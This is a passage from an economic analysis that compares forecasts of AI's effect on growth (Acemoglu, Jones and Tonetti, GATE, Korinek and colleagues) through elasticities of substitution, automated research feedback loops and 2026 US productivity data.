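Ten times the labour then gives 5.7 times the output instead of 6.5. When capital adjusts, a constant research share instead raises the gain from 22-fold to 35-fold, because output grows by more than the tenfold rise in research that the table assumes. If research needed only researchers and no equipment, γ would be 0.54 and the gain with capital fixed would be 8.4-fold.

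Scarce land lowers the long-run figure. With a land share of 0.05, the 22-fold gain falls to about 18-fold.

An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 0.5 has a much larger effect while capital is fixed. With ten times the labour, research then raises the output gain only from 2.2-fold to 2.3-fold, because ideas that make labour more productive run into the same shortage of equipment as additional workers do. If ideas made capital more productive to the same degree, the gain would be about 4.9-fold. The evidence favours the 2.3-fold figure, because estimates by Young and by Jones and Tonetti imply that the productivity of US capital has been falling.

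### How long the gain takes

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030, or 28 log points. The share of GDP that goes to research stays the same, so research input also rises by 32 percent. With γ = 0.35, the stock of ideas moves toward a level about 10 percent above its path without AI, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent above that path, compared with 0.2 percent in the substantial scenario.

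The gain is slow because a larger research budget raises the growth rate of ideas, which is low to begin with. In the extreme scenario, that rate rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. After a small permanent increase in research, the economy takes about 14 years to reach half of the eventual gain. Most of the increase in research in the extreme scenario comes after 2027, so it has little time to raise output before 2030.

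A tenfold increase in research raises output faster, because ideas at first grow ten times as fast. The table below uses Korinek and colleagues' growth rate and γ. In the last column, capital catches up through a constant saving rate, under the same assumptions as in the earlier section on capital.

| Years after labour and research rise tenfold | Stock of ideas | Output, capital fixed | Output, capital catches up |
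|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 14 |
| Eventually | 2.2 | 6.5 | 22 |

If AI labour did no research, capital growth alone would raise output after ten years to 6.4 times what it would be in an economy without AI. With research, output is 50% higher than that.

Korinek and colleagues describe the research effects they estimate as "likely a lower bound". In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not help AI take over more tasks. The scenario's assumed cost savings already include any improvement that AI makes to AI.

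### Fixed factors inside research

Research can run short of capital, just as production can. A chemist needs a laboratory, and an AI researcher needs chips to test a new training method. Suppose the amount of research equipment is fixed, equipment accounts for 40 percent of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between equipment and researchers is 0.5. Increasing the number of researchers tenfold then raises research input only 2.2-fold. If capital is also fixed in the rest of the economy, output eventually rises 4.7-fold instead of 6.5-fold.

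This elasticity has been hard to estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They measured how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response. The increase implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

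However, AI models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment now takes far more computing power than it did in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

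Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages are rough reconstructions. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The true elasticity could be above or below one.

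Coordination is another possible bottleneck. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next, so even an unlimited number of them could not finish these rounds in ten minutes. Unlike a second factory making the same car, a second team making the same discovery also adds nothing.

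The exponent λ allows for some duplication, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead assumes a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise this ceiling. For instance, a good simulator would let the engineers test many changes to the factory at the same time. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with all the information the existing copies have. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

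Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If human researchers move to the tasks that remain and σ between tasks is 0.5, halving the human share quadruples the maximum research output. Greater efficiency brings output closer to that maximum but cannot raise it.

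### When growth keeps accelerating

Research by itself does not make growth accelerate in today's economy, because people do the work and investment cannot produce more people. If AI could do every job, investors could buy labour in the same way as machines. Erdil and Besiroglu then write output as

Y = A · K^β

where A is TFP, K includes AI workers as well as equipment, and β is the combined exponent of all inputs that investment can increase. If K and research spending both grow in proportion to output, growth accelerates when

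γ + β > 1

With γ = 0.32 and a land share of 0.05, the sum of γ and the non-land share is 0.32 + 0.95 = 1.27. Doubling K and research spending would eventually multiply output by 2.4, so the economy could invest more than twice as much in the next round.

If AI automated research but people still did all the production, only ordinary capital would count towards β. The sum would be 0.32 + 0.35 = 0.67, so growth would not keep accelerating. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

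AI research may be an exception, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would lead to ever faster software progress without new chips. The table restates their conditions in terms of γ for AI software, where c is the exponent on computing in the Cobb-Douglas case.

| Elasticity between researchers and computing | Condition for ever faster progress |
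|---|---|
| Above 1 | γ > 1 |
| 1 | (1−c) · γ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If φ were above one, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The other conditions may be met, since γ could be much higher for software than for the whole economy. Earlier Epoch AI research put the chance of a software-only loop at roughly even if researchers are the only input.

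A low elasticity still allows a burst of progress. If it is 0.7 and computing accounts for 40 percent of research spending, unlimited AI researchers can raise research input 8.5-fold before the shortage of computing prevents further gains.

Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if two elasticities add up to more than one. The first measures how existing algorithms affect the search for better ones, and the second measures how much that search benefits when better algorithms make AI a more capable researcher. They estimate that, to meet this condition, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

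By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the 9 percent figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon. They also warn that AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. A rapid acceleration in AI research would then have a much smaller effect on GDP.

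The most dramatic forecast comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the economy still reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years.

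Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the scenarios in which research adds 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. The two results are compatible because the scenarios take AI's abilities as given and calculate the effect of a larger research budget, while in the simulation research also improves the technology that does the research. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation is the main thing to measure.

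Trammell adds a condition that such models usually leave out. Even where the standard equations predict an explosion, the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling on useful parallel research rises:

| The ceiling rises | Result once AI does all research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Explosion, as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology, but slower than research input | A slower explosion |
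| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Faster growth, but perhaps no lasting acceleration |

Nobody has measured this speed. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and recording when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

Even explosive progress in software would not automatically cause explosive growth in GDP. Better algorithms mostly raise x by increasing the number or ability of AI workers, and the limits from earlier sections still apply to x. The table shows what happens if better software multiplies the 30 million US worker-equivalents in the main case for 2027 while other capital stays fixed.

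| AI labour from the same chips | Output, capital–labour σ = 1 | Output, capital–labour σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| × 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| × 100 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

### Does broad automation matter more than research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that they expect AI to add more to economic growth by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by doing research. They accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They are arguing against the view, held by many heads of AI companies, that AI will benefit the economy mainly through scientific discovery.

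Their main evidence is that they can trace little of past growth to formal research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and TFP by 0.8 percent. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the TFP growth. Adding a similar amount for public research gives 0.4 points, about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. More capital explains about half, and better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

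This accounting understates the contribution of research, because firms add some of the capital only because technology has improved. When TFP rises by 1 percent, firms invest more, and output per worker eventually rises by 1/0.6, or 1.7 percent. The 0.4 points of TFP growth then account for about 0.7 points of labour productivity growth, which is still only 35 percent of the total.

The same evidence casts doubt on γ. Erdil and Barnett point out that Bloom and colleagues assume all TFP growth comes from research. If only half of it does, γ for TFP is about 0.16 instead of 0.32. With capital fixed and research proportional to labour, ten times the labour would then give 5.8 times the output instead of 8.4.

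Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, while a 1 percent increase in research raises it by at most 0.3 percent. This is correct, but 1 percent of all labour is far more work than 1 percent of research labour. By their own figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so research uses the equivalent of only about 8 million of 165 million workers. A given number of AI workers therefore raises research input by a much larger percentage than it raises total labour.

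The following table compares using all 30 million AI worker-equivalents from the main case in production with using them all in research. Capital is fixed, and AI can do every task in both production and research. The research columns use the ideas equation and assume that TFP would grow by 1 percent a year without AI.

| Time since AI labour arrived | Output gain, all in production | All in research, γ = 0.32 | All in research, γ = 0.16 |
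|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 years | 11% | 15% | 7% |
| 10 years | 11% | 24% | 12% |
| Eventually | 11% | 64% | 28% |

Research overtakes production after three to four years with the usual γ, and after about nine years with half that value. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that most AI labour will do ordinary work, but wrong if they infer that an additional AI worker is worth more in ordinary work than in research. Companies will tend to use too little AI for research because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, part of the value of a company's discovery goes to its competitors and customers.

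The table also assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's job, which Erdil and Barnett dispute. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists, including preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes, and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning. If AI did only those six and σ between tasks were 0.5, unlimited AI labour would raise research input 1.8-fold if the displaced researchers stayed idle and 3.1-fold if they all moved to the other tasks. TFP would eventually rise by 20 to 43 percent.

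Some of the eight remaining tasks, such as planning a study, require long concentration and coordination but no physical presence. Agents have become much better at these since Erdil and Barnett made their list, so the share of tasks that AI can do is probably higher now. Laboratory work is still a serious limit in medicine and chemistry, but a much smaller one in mathematics and software.

Critics respond that AI research is likely to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, few laws restrict how companies do the work, and a bad idea leads only to a failed experiment, whereas a surgeon's mistake can kill a patient. AI companies also understand this job better than any other and have detailed records of how their staff do it. If AI takes over this research early, the better algorithms it develops could increase the supply of AI labour for every other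 job.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that the loop would get far before computing ran short. In AI, software efficiency and the computing used for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress in software depends on experiments. They acknowledge that these similar growth rates do not show how strongly the two complement each other. They also argue that programming tools have automated much of researchers' work without dramatically speeding up science. That argument has weakened, because the tools they had in mind could not complete long projects unaided, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI has been helping its developers more over time.

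Over the next few years, AI labour will probably raise output more through broad automation than through research. AI labour in production raises GDP as soon as firms can use it, while most discoveries raise it only after testing, investment and adoption. Over ten years or more, research could add at least as much as production, particularly if AI can do laboratory work and the economy builds the equipment that new ideas require.

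## Why do published forecasts differ so much?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Ten are 1.5 points or less, and two are 18 and 30. The models behind them have much in common, and most of the variation comes from a few numbers that the modellers chose.

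### Acemoglu: less than 1 percent in ten years

The lowest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* applies Hulten's theorem. According to Cunningham, Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of US tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That is 4.6 percent of all tasks. Labour costs on each automated task fall by 27 percent. The last step is to multiply by labour's share of costs, and the published result implies a share of 0.57:

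0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by 0.71 percent over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on tasks that depend heavily on context.

This method keeps the quantity of AI labour small because it counts savings only on work that people already do. Suppose the insurance office sends 100 letters a day at $10 each, and AI cuts the cost to $7.30 each. The method records a saving of $270 a day. If AI could write 100,000 letters a day, the recorded saving would still be $270, even if the office could use the extra letters profitably.

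In the worker-equivalents used in earlier sections, 4.6 percent of the work of 165 million people is about 8 million, a quarter of the 30 million estimated for the end of 2027. Acemoglu's AI workers also cost 73 percent as much as the people they replace. With capital fixed, output would rise by 2.7 percent if they cost nothing and everyone they displaced found other work.

Other forecasters have used the same kind of multiplication and reached much higher figures. The table includes two of these forecasts, one by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek and one by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

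| Forecast | Work affected | Gain on that work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks | Labour costs fall 27% | TFP +0.7% in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 10% of GDP | Labour costs fall 25%, later 40% | GDP +1.5% by 2035 |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 12% of work | Costs fall 36% | TFP +3% by 2030 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% of work | Workers produce 30% more | Output +18% in ten years |

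Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different values from the same research literature and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The formula alone therefore doesn't produce a low forecast.

Acemoglu's result depends most on its estimate that AI can profitably do 4.6 percent of tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, output would rise by only about 10 percent even if AI did those tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, all displaced workers moved to other tasks, and capital kept pace. The result is a reasonable estimate for AI that firms use in one task out of twenty. It looks too low as a forecast for the 2030s, because the 4.6 percent estimate dates from 2024, when AI systems could not carry out long tasks unaided.

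### Jones and Tonetti: growth that accelerates slowly

Jones and Tonetti allow machines to take over nearly everything, including research, and still find that growth can stay close to 2 percent for decades. In their model, firms do a fixed set of tasks, using capital or labour for each, whichever is cheaper. New ideas make machines better at every task, so machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

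The feedback is slow because tasks are strong complements. In the March 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3. They infer it from the measured elasticity between capital and labour, which most studies put at 0.3 to 0.7. When labour becomes expensive, firms can use more capital on tasks that machines already do, or give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ between tasks includes only the first, so σ must be lower. The argument is sound, but it gives only an upper limit for σ. The falling share of income going to computers also suggests that σ is below one, but doesn't show how far below.

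The ceiling on output when displaced workers stay idle depends on σ through the earlier formula, f^(−σ/(1−σ)), where f is the share of GDP from tasks AI doesn't do. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If AI took over half of all labour, and that half accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by 19 percent at σ = 0.3. It would rise by 48 percent if the displaced workers all moved to the tasks that people still do.

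Jones seems to have lowered σ since March. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises a journal article in which Jones finds that GDP would rise by 19 percent if half of all inputs were taken over by AI. By the formula above, that result requires σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent, and at σ = 0.5 output would double.

### Two calibrations, two futures

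Jones and Tonetti run their model under two sets of assumptions. In the slow case, machines keep improving as they have throughout US business since 1950. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
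| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | Infinite, unless some tasks stay human |

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the last entry only marks the date at which the fast calibration stops being realistic. Before that date, it still gives far higher output than the slow calibration.

A number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ determines whether growth eventually explodes. It measures how strongly each round of automation speeds up the next:

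Φ ≈ (g_L + b/(1−σ)) / g_Y

Here b is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. People become g_L = 0.5 percent more productive at their tasks each year, and GDP initially grows by g_Y = 3 percent a year, including population growth. Growth explodes if Φ is above one.

slow: (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3 = 0.98

fast: (0.5 + 4.0/0.7) / 3 = 2.07

The slow calibration is almost exactly at the threshold. If machines took over 1.8 percent of human tasks a year instead of 1.7, growth would eventually explode, but too late to make a visible difference this century. With σ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, Φ would be 1.3, and a rough formula in the paper would put the explosion about 170 years away. The same formula gives 23 years for the fast calibration, although the explosion takes nearly 40 years in the full simulation.

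The speed of automation, b, is the least reliable number in the model. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the true speed were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The slow calibration uses the 3.6, so a modest error in ChatGPT's estimates could change it substantially.

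The results changed as Jones and Tonetti revised their model. In January 2026 they reported that output would be 19 percent above trend by 2060, but in March they reported 13 percent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, shows almost no change in the slow case, but growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent instead of 9.6. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor 2026), a blog post on a talk by Jones, says growth reaches 13 percent in 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. Growth in the fast case thus rose even though the lower σ made tasks stronger complements.

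### Objections to the slow result

Coey argues that little in the model is specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Coey wrote about the January version and makes several objections besides the one about AI helping people with their remaining tasks:

- A single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together. In practice, companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding back output.
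- The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own improvement.
- Jones and Tonetti fit the model to data from the past 40 years or more, but AI may make research itself more productive than it was in that period.
- The model has no digital workers, whose number could grow through separate investment in AI.

The objection about directed research is the strongest. Growth stays low in the slow calibration because the last human tasks take a long time to automate, yet those are the tasks on which a successful inventor would earn the most. Adding digital workers to the model would change its results less than Coey suggests, because capital in the model can already replace people completely in any task it can do. A separate stock of AI workers would help only if it grew faster than other capital or could do tasks that other machines can't.

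The March version came out 18 days after Coey's post and does not cite it. The March version's fast calibration partly addresses the objection about historical data, but the model still has a single stock of ideas and no separate AI labour.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects robots to match typical workers around 2030. The blog attributes Jones's forecast of slow growth almost entirely to the low σ, but the formula for Φ suggests that the speed of automation matters more. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from 0.98 to 1.3, while raising the speed of automation from 1.7 to 4 percent increases it to 2.07. This helps the blog's main argument, which is about how soon robots will arrive. However, the evidence for 2030 is thin, consisting mostly of AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which the blog expects to carry over to physical work.

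### GATE: growth above 20 percent before full automation

Epoch AI's GATE model gives the highest forecast on Cunningham's list. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power and better algorithms, computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available, and the resulting output pays for more investment. The number of AI workers can therefore grow as fast as investors buy chips and engineers improve them.

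GATE's tasks are complements too, but weaker ones than in Jones and Tonetti's model. Potlogea and Ho give its substitution parameter as ρ = −0.65, which corresponds to

σ = 1/(1−ρ) = 1/1.65 = 0.61

With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The weak-link formulas from an earlier section explain how growth can be so high while people still do most tasks. If AI labour is unlimited in 30 percent of tasks and displaced workers all move to the rest, effective labour rises by a factor of

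0.7^(−1/(1−0.61)) ≈ 2.5

Reaching that level in five years, with capital keeping pace, means growth of about 20 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, the factor would be 1.7 and growth over the same five years about 11 percent a year. GATE's growth rate is thus high mainly because the gain arrives so quickly. If AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, growth would soon fall back.

Three assumptions make the gain arrive quickly:

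- GATE counts a task as automated when AI becomes able to do it, and leaves out the time that firms need to adopt AI.
- A single planner, who knows how AI will develop, makes all investment decisions for the benefit of consumers.
- The planner invests enormous sums. For 2025, the model recommended spending $25 trillion on AI, or 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with commitments of $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate project.

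Epoch AI added three optional frictions to make the results less extreme. One reduces investment because AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. Another makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. The first two lower the recommended investment for 2025 from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and still exceeds 30 percent around full automation.

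GATE's default path has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, but Potlogea and Ho call the model's near-term results "far too aggressive to be plausible". Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, according to Cunningham. Potlogea and Ho argue that GATE is still informative, because growth accelerates under such a wide range of settings that nobody should confidently rule out explosive growth.

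The argument is good evidence that task complementarity alone does not prevent fast growth, but it is weaker evidence about timing, because none of the three frictions accounts for the years that firms spend reorganising or the robots that physical tasks require. GATE also leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which lowers its forecasts.

### The models side by side

The table compares these models with the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

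| | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | GATE, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of AI labour | Enough for 4.6% of today's work | Enough for 12% of today's work | Part of a capital stock that grows with output | Grows with computing power |
| Share of tasks | 4.6% | 12% | 81% by 2023, including all earlier machines, and rising | 30% when growth passes 20%, later up to 100% |
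| σ between tasks | Not needed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Capital supply | Left out of the TFP figure | Elasticity (ε) of 3 | A fifth of output invested each year | Planner chooses, but fast expansion costs more |
| Research channel | None | Very small by 2030 | Ideas improve machines and speed up automation | Better chips and AI software |
| Horizon | 10 years | 2030 | 2060 and later | About two decades |
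| Result | TFP +0.7% | GDP +8.3% | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or infinite output around 2060 | Growth of 23% in 2027 |

Some of the forecasts measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.7 percent is the total rise in TFP over ten years, while the 23 percent for 2027 is growth in a single year. Acemoglu's figure also leaves out the capital that firms would add.

The table also shows that σ cannot explain most of the disagreement. Korinek and colleagues use an only slightly lower σ than GATE, but their GDP gain by 2030 is smaller than one year of GATE's growth. The two models differ far more in how much AI labour they allow and how quickly capital can grow.

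### Changing one assumption at a time

A simple model can show how much each assumption matters. Suppose AI labour equals the US labour force of 165 million, and AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Displaced workers move freely to other tasks, capital is fixed, and AI does no research. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 both between tasks and between capital and labour.

Let a be AI labour divided by human labour, and m the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI labour is plentiful enough to do all the work in its own tasks, effective labour rises by a factor of

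E = 1 / (m²/a + (1−m)²) = 1 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 1.72

and output by a factor of

Y₁/Y₀ = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/E) = 1.34

Each row after the first in the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | New value | Output gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34% |
| AI labour | 8 million, as in Acemoglu's estimate | 3% |
| AI labour | 100 times the human labour force | 44% |
| Share of tasks | 4.6% | 6% |
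| Share of tasks | 100% | 43% |
| σ between tasks | 0.3 | 30% |
| σ between tasks | 0.6 | 35% |
| Displaced workers | Nobody changes tasks | 16% |
| σ between capital and labour | 1 | 39% |
| Capital | Keeps pace with output | 72% |
| Research | AI raises research input 1.7-fold for ten years | 39% |

Assuming less AI labour or a smaller share of tasks for AI lowers the forecast gain in output most, and allowing capital to grow raises it most. Changing these assumptions can reduce a moderate forecast to a few percent, but no single change produces a tenfold gain. Even with a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, output rises by less than half, because people still do 70 percent of the tasks and the capital stock has not grown.

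The picture changes when several assumptions change together:

| Assumptions changed | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 100 times the AI labour, and AI can do all tasks | 2.5 times |
| 100 times the AI labour, and capital keeps pace | 2.0 times |
| AI can do all tasks, and capital keeps pace | 2.0 times |
| All three | 101 times |

Abundant AI labour, nearly complete automation and rapid growth in capital together raise output 101-fold, while any two of them roughly double it. A forecast of a tenfold or larger gain therefore has to assume all three. Matthew Barnett's tenfold gain from remote work alone is an exception, and it requires remote and in-person work to be close substitutes. Scarce land would lower the 101-fold gain to about 17-fold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and other inputs were 0.5.

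Economists and AI researchers can disagree about both the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and when it matters. In this model, the difference in σ between GATE and Jones and Tonetti matters most late in automation, when people do only a few tasks. With AI in 30 percent of tasks, σ makes almost no difference to output. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts and capital kept pace, output would rise 27-fold at σ = 0.3 and about 316-fold at σ = 0.6.

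Research has a small effect in the first table because ten years is a short time for new ideas to accumulate. The test also leaves out the indirect effects of research, which could change the other assumptions by making chips cheaper or enabling AI to do more tasks. These indirect effects are the main reason growth eventually explodes in Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration.

### What the 2026 data can distinguish

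AI labour raises output without raising the hours people work, so it should show up as higher labour productivity. The first official estimate of US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The revised figure is 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

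One quarter says little about the trend. Compared with a year earlier, productivity was up 2.4 percent. The longer averages are less striking too:

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Growth since 2019 has been faster than in the previous business cycle, but that cycle began with the financial crisis, and the current rate is close to the average since 1947. Much of the time since 2019 also came before AI agents could do long tasks.

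These data can't confirm or reject Acemoglu's forecast, because the extra 0.07 points a year it predicts is smaller than an ordinary revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of growth over the past year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points below the revised one. Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration is equally hard to test, because it puts income in 2040 only about 3 percent above where steady 2 percent growth would.

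The fast calibration, by contrast, has already overshot actual growth. It starts in 2020 with income per person growing by 4.2 percent a year, but productivity has grown at little more than half that rate. The US economy could still move onto such a path later. GATE's default settings also overshot, since investors spent far less than $25 trillion on AI in 2025. That error is evidence against GATE's planner more than against GATE's account of what AI labour could produce.

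Productivity data also put a rough upper limit on how much AI labour has added so far. Productivity grew by 2.4 percent over the past year. Without AI it might have grown by 1.5 to 2.2 percent, which leaves 0.2 to 0.9 points for AI and everything else that changed. The rough count of AI agents earlier in this discussion implied that they could raise potential output by 5 percent by the end of 2026. At most about a fifth of that gain appeared in productivity over the past year. Firms may not have found enough work for the agents, or the agents may complete less of it than assumed.

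Nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, engines and computers. Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next to do so. In that case, AI could contribute a great deal while total growth stayed at 2 percent, and comparing growth with past averages would not reveal that contribution.

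Differences between industries don't show whether AI caused the recent productivity gains either. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year, so the gains came from other industries, as one would expect if AI mostly helped with office work. But manufacturing productivity was already growing by only 0.1 percent a year in the previous business cycle, long before AI agents existed.

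Data from the next few years should be more informative. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in the year before the start of 2030. These differences are much larger than a revision of a few tenths of a point, but a recession or an ordinary boom could still make the first two scenarios hard to tell apart.
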